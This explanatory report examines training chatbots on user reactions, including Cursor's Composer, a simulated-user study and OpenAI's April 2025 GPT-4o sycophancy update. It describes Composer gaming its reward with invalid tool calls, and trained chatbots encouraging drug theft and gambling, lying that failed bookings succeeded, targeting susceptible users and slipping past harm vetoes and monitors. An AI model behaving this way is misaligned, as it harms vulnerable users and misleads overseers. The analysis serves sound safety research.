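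The developers correct even these signals in several ways. They group annotators by how active they are and by how and when they chat, so that one group's habits do not dominate. They then estimate which signals reflect satisfaction, and have found session time more reliable than the number of turns. Finally, they discard any example below a basic standard of quality, because people sometimes enjoy a reply for being broken and funny. They stop training as soon as the variety of replies drops sharply, often by the second pass over the data. The report gives no figures for these findings, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effects were.

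A coding assistant can use a more concrete signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' responses to its work. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of live interactions, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model, tests the new version and releases it if it is not significantly worse.

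In an A/B test, users kept Composer's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups, given how sensitive Chai's users were to delays.

Two kinds of reward hacking appeared in the live product. Composer sometimes calls tools, for example to read a file, and the team had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. This stopped when the team began counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

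The first case is a new form of selection bias. With thumbs and hearts, the user chooses which responses get a label, but here the model's own behaviour determined this, and training exploited it. The second case is the reverse of what happened at Meta AI, where training on hearts made questions rarer. Both rewards misjudged clarifying questions because their value appears only after the user answers.

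Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product, because real users will not tolerate a model that only seems to do well. This is plausible for code, which either works or breaks, but less convincing for a companion chatbot, whose users may welcome the behaviour that earns the reward.

### Five ways to use a reaction model

Developers can use a reaction model to influence a chatbot in at least five ways. These methods differ in how much the model can change the chatbot's replies and in whether they need scores that are comparable across prompts.

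| Method | Example | How far it can push replies | Needs comparable scores across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at reply time | Chai | Up to $N$-fold with $N$ candidates | No |
| Weighted reward | Meta AI | No fixed limit; the KL penalty slows it | No, in theory |
| Constraint | Proposed for Meta AI | Freely among replies that meet the constraint | Yes, with a fixed minimum |
| Selection of training data | Meta's character chatbots | Up to $N$-fold per round | Only for a cut-off |
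| Release check | Meta AI | Only among the versions already trained | No, with the same prompts |

The limit on filtering is easy to calculate. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of replies, it appears in at least one of $N$ independent candidates with probability at most

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

so even a reward model that always picks it cannot raise its share further. For "bye", with $p = 0.72\%$ and four candidates, the ceiling is 2.8%. Training Meta AI with the larger heart weight took the share to the same level. But training can repeat the process. If the chatbot fully learned from the chosen replies and then chose among four new ones, the ceiling would be 11% after the second round.

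Filtering is also easy to reverse, since the developer can switch off the reward model without changing the chatbot. However, it requires generating several replies to every message. Selecting training data has a similar limit in each round and moves the extra computation to training, but the chatbot keeps what it learns. Meta rebuilds this dataset for every new version, so errors can still accumulate unless annotators or other checks catch them.

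A weighted reward lets a strong reaction compensate for a worse answer. Suppose answer A has a helpfulness score of 2.0 and a heart score of 1, while answer B, a cheerful goodbye, has scores of 0.5 and 5. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, A's reward is 1.50 and B's is 0.85. Raising the heart weight to 0.3 puts B ahead, 1.85 to 1.70. A constraint that requires a helpfulness score of at least 1 would exclude B at any weight.

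Meta AI's setup was looser than this example because each reward model had its own set of prompts. As the paper describes it, a reply to a prompt from the heart set received no reward for being helpful. Han and colleagues suggest, as future work, rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is high, which should still allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

A fixed minimum has a problem they do not discuss. A model trained on comparisons may give a score of 1 to a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. With the character chatbots, for example, Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores. They got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because their reward model scored longer conversations lower. They switched to picking the prompts whose replies varied most in score. Instead of a fixed minimum, a developer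 could require each reply to score at least as high as the old chatbot's reply to the same prompt. Any constant the model adds to all scores for that prompt then cancels out.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) compares a gated combination of rewards with a weighted sum for the search assistant of RedNote, a Chinese social media app. In a live test, the new assistant, which used the gate, had better engagement than the one already in use and gave few bad answers. The test does not show whether the gate works better than a weighted sum with real users, because it did not compare the two.

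A release check puts the least pressure on the chatbot to earn reactions, because the reaction model only helps to accept or reject a finished version. Han and colleagues recommend it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since the heart model mainly measures tone. If a company tests many versions and always keeps the one with the most hearts, the checks become a slow form of training, and the chatbot will drift towards whatever earns hearts even though no version was trained on them.

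### What a seven-day engagement test cannot show

The tests on Meta's character chatbots measure whether people use the product more, not whether it does them good. Depth rises when someone sends more messages, whether because they enjoy the conversation, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, or because they are lonely and have stopped calling their friends. For a practical assistant, a better first answer may even lower depth by ending the conversation sooner.

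Depth also leaves out people who did not use the product during the test, so it can rise when people leave. If 50 people send two messages each and 50 send 20, the average is 11. If a new version drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among the remaining 75 people is 14, a 27% increase, although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, so the two figures need to be read together.

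A week is also a short time for a test. At Chai, the differences in retention kept growing over the 30 days, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of elapsed time. Chai's short tests of conversation length favoured the continuation label, but the retry label did better on retention after a month, so a team with only the early figures would have picked the label that kept fewer users.

Existing users also complicate short tests. MiniMax found that people with a long attachment to a character often rejected a new model, even one the company considered better, because the character no longer sounded like itself. Some complained on social media or switched back. A new style can also attract people at first and then bore them. MiniMax eventually built a way to test new models only on characters a user had not met before. This removes the effect of users' attachment to a character's old style,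 but not the effect of novelty.

An average can hide harm to a few people. If a chatbot becomes slightly more entertaining for most users but encourages a small number to withdraw from their families, both engagement measures may rise. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studies how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to vulnerable users in real transcripts, and how those responses change from week to week. It notes that companies rarely disclose which rewards they train on, so outsiders who find a harmful pattern usually cannot tell whether training on user reactions helped cause it. To find out, a company would have to follow both groups of an A/B test for months and measure something other than use, such as loneliness, sleep or whether people later regretted the time they spent.

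## When approval becomes the target: simulated users and the GPT-4o update

It would be unethical to train a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people as an experiment, but researchers can try this with simulated users. Because they control the rest of the setup, they can show that training on approval caused a change in behaviour, though not that real people would give the same ratings. Real people did use OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and many complained of absurd flattery. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

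### Four situations in which honesty costs approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to drink, steal or gamble | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
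| Booking: the user wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

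Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10 in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the advice setting. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the rating model assigned to it, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5 gave a rating of 6.8.

They then counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up, the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and the rest as unrated. They did this because the models were very bad at leaving most replies unrated when asked to give thumbs directly.

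The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They evaluated the version with the highest ratings because they assumed a developer would choose it too.

The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had safety training and at first behaved well except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

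Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Chatbots trained with a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations did too, although more slowly and less reliably. The behaviour is therefore not specific to one model or to KTO. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming, a form of reward hacking in which the chatbot gets good ratings in ways that don't serve the user.

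### When one user in fifty is susceptible

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with their drinking would be angry if it told them to carry on. For the therapy setting, the researchers therefore simulated two groups of users. Susceptible users, whom the paper calls gameable, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to carry on, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot was also given notes that described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent.

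With only 2% susceptible users, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour, but almost only with them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why rarity offers so little protection. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 3 = -2.88,$$

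so training should suppress it. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06. That gain is too small to stand out in a product's statistics, but it is positive however few such users there are. In general, if encouragement gains $a$ points from a susceptible user and loses $b$ from anyone else, it pays whenever

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{susceptible} \mid \text{clues})}{\Pr(\text{not susceptible} \mid \text{clues})} > \frac{b}{a}.$$

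If 2% of users are susceptible and $a = b$, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. In the simulation, a note that someone is gullible easily meets this condition because only susceptible users get such notes, but real clues would usually be weaker.

The researchers' method of simulating thumbs ratings may also have strengthened the effect. As published, the algorithm gives a thumbs up to only the top 6.25% of conversations. If encouraged users gave higher ratings than everyone else, their 2% of conversations would account for 32% of the thumbs up. Something similar could happen in a product whose most dependent users are also its most enthusiastic raters.

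In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible, and the researchers changed the clues that identified them. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned to target users faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful at first. When there were no notes and the two groups wrote similar messages, the chatbot struggled to distinguish them in a single exchange but did so easily in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the user's later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% with the others, so it also harmed users it had misidentified, who had never rewarded such behaviour.

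This kind of targeting is a particular danger with user feedback. A chatbot normally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. When the user is the rater, their messages and stored history reveal much more about them.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training, using comparisons from two public datasets split into good and bad examples. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful. One likely reason is that the safety data came from other conversations, so the chatbot learned to behave well in those while the simulated thumbs still rewarded encouragement in the therapy conversations. Meta AI's training had a similar gap between its heart prompts and its helpfulness prompts.

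As a second safeguard, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training, and they discarded any that it judged harmful. They tried versions of this veto that used a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and another that used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to veto this, although it was given the failed booking result and instructions that described hiding errors as deception. Users would soon have discovered the lie when they looked for their ticket, but they might never have discovered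 that the discouragement hid a failed booking.

In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline cases that passed. This is a general weakness of filtering by a cut-off. The passing replies closest to the forbidden behaviour may still get the best ratings, so training continues to push the chatbot towards that behaviour.

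Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers used two sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in 2023. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. They also used a test that measures toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when all users were susceptible, and they matched the original model's when 2% were. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, which could give a developer false confidence.

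The harmful behaviour also appeared outside the situations used in training. A chatbot trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. The benchmarks didn't detect the problem because they contain tasks like quiz questions and poems, and no conversations like one in which a lonely user asks for permission to gamble. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, but usually only the developer has them.

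Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also of limited help. When the researchers asked one of the trained therapy models to plan its replies in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes planned to deceive the user for the user's benefit. A monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would have missed most of these cases. However, the scratchpad notes came from an extreme prompt that repeatedly demanded deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

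### Whether the simulation exaggerates

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the users to reward harm. In the booking setting the tool consistently failed, and in the advice setting harmful choices led to good experiences and better ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this setup are unrealistic. They answer that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would, and that in the 2% experiment only a small minority of users need to give such ratings. Testing real people over repeated rounds of training would have been very costly and possibly unethical.

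This answer supports the claim that a risk exists. Thumbs ratings on potentially disempowering conversations with Claude showed that some real users approve of replies that may harm them. The booking problem could also plausibly arise in any product whose users cannot see what an agent has done. Kongsilp's 2026 experiment, in which simulated customers thanked an agent for work it had failed to do, reproduced part of that problem with a different model and training method. But those customers were also simulated, and thanking an agent out of politeness is a different weakness from wanting encouragement.

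Another objection is that the training pushed harder for approval than a real developer would. The chatbot trained on every round's highest and lowest ratings until approval stopped rising, and in the basic setup no other reward competed with approval. A real developer would usually give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a small weight beside rewards for accuracy and safety. Williams and colleagues reply that KTO is a weak optimiser, because it finds new behaviour only by random sampling, and that stronger methods should make manipulation more effective. But when they tried optimising over as many as ten turns, training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than optimising over one or two.

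Their reply answers doubts about the algorithm better than doubts about the objective, because a stronger algorithm would also be better at satisfying a competing reward for honesty. The experiments with safety data come closest to testing a competing reward, but they did not penalise harmful replies in the conversations where those replies earned approval. The simulation does not show how small the weight on thumbs ratings must be, or how strong the competing reward must be, before the behaviour disappears.

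Using one language model to rate another adds a further doubt, since the chatbot may have learned to please Llama in ways that would not please people. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF can teach models to convince human judges that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate, because outside judges should be harder to exploit than users. Wen and colleagues' result supports the idea that real people can be misled in this way, but it is not evidence that models target vulnerable people.

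### Five days in April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. The fullest official account of the April update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI internally called the update HH and the previous version GG.

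| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI released GG |
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout of HH began |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that HH was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began returning users to GG, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI published a first, short explanation |
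| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published the longer account |

HH flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the model had become too sycophantic.

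OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

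A toy calculation shows how changes that look safe separately can fail together. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer, and the primary reward gives the candid one a lead of 0.30. Three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy gives the flattering answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\beta})$, where $\Delta$ is the remaining lead.

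| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| One | 0.18 | 2.7% |
| Two | 0.06 | 23% |
| Three | −0.06 | 77% |

A small test of any one change might not detect an increase from 0.2% to 2.7%. With all three in place, removing any one would have cut the flattery from 77% to 23%. These numbers are invented, and memory and fresher data are not rewards, so their effects need not add up this neatly. But the example shows why there may be no simple answer to which change caused the failure.

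### Why OpenAI launched it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts and a small A/B test. HH did well in most of them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

The doubts came from people who had talked to the model. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH "off", too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees recalled an internal chat channel set up to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but says the testers were concerned mainly with tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched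 the model after giving more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and product use. Once the ratings are a training reward, more thumbs up may show only that the training worked. The other two measures can share the same bias, because a user who enjoys flattery may choose the flattering answer and use the product more.

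*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's statement of 29 April, offers a partial explanation for why so many people complained about a model that the test group had liked. It says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions change over time. A post on OpenAI's forum quotes the statement at more length. Praise may please someone the first time and annoy them by the tenth. But people who complain in public are a self-selected group, like people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the backlash does not prove that most users disliked HH. A model can also be bad for its users even if most of them like it.

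### How much the thumbs reward explains

OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It also defended the feedback as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. In BlenderBot's public ratings, a thumbs down was more informative than a thumbs up, which gives this defence some support. But the defence does not cover thumbs-up ratings, which are mainly what flattery earns.

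Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their report is more definite than the May account and makes user approval a more likely cause. But it is a newspaper's summary of an internal finding, without figures or a description of how the teams tested it.

OpenAI published no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. To see how three changes interacted, the company would have needed to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. It may have some of these results, since it tests adjustments separately before combining them, but it has published none.

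The thumbs reward also cannot explain all of the sycophancy. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, so GG, the version OpenAI returned to, already had the problem. If the thumbs reward was first used in HH, something else made GG sycophantic.

It is unclear whether HH was the first model to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was surprised that it seemed to be, because OpenAI had been collecting these ratings for a couple of years. But in its statement of 29 April, OpenAI described them as feedback it already used to teach its models. HH may have been the first model trained with the ratings as a separate reward, or its training may have added another reward to an earlier use of them.

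OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the simulation, notes about the user helped the chatbot find susceptible people. Nothing published about HH shows such targeting. Its flattery seems to have been indiscriminate, which is one reason users noticed it within days.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the second account but considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, argued that no reward should come from users. Shear said that a model that cheats on a user reward learns to manipulate people, which is worse than the bad mathematics that results from cheating on a mathematics reward. The simulation supports the concern about manipulation but does not show that every use of thumbs ratings is unsafe.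 A ban on user rewards would also remove a source of information about failures that annotators miss. The case for a ban is strongest when user ratings serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### What changed by late 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a model based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to offer trial releases to volunteers in some cases and to publish fuller notes on each update. These changes address the mistaken decision in April. A sycophancy test would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious, but the simulation suggests such a test could miss a model that behaves badly only with a few users.

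None of these commitments rules out training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, OpenAI had said only that it was revising how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if the company can measure satisfaction well. Return visits alone are not an adequate measure, because people returned to HH more often.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measurements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it also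 applied its internal sycophancy tests to the new personalities users could choose. These results show that a developer can reduce sycophancy considerably, but not whether OpenAI did so by removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward, giving them less weight or adding something to counteract them.

Later work focused on the vulnerable minority. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update on 3 October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The 2% in the simulation is almost 30 times that share, but the two figures measure different things, since a person in crisis may not reward harmful replies.

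Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases don't measure the harm done by HH or by training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because HH was the default for only a few days but many of the troubling conversations lasted weeks or months.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to seek users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", and presents this as a return to chasing engagement at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase is too vague to confirm that reading,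 since it could mean training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or using complaints to find bugs.

OpenAI also uses such signals for a more limited purpose in GPT-5, where a router chooses whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. According to Knowt's study notes, *GPT-5 System Card*, the router learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. A biased signal could make the router choose the wrong model, but it could not introduce a new kind of flattery, because the router does not write the replies. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reviewer's own five tests gave a different impression.
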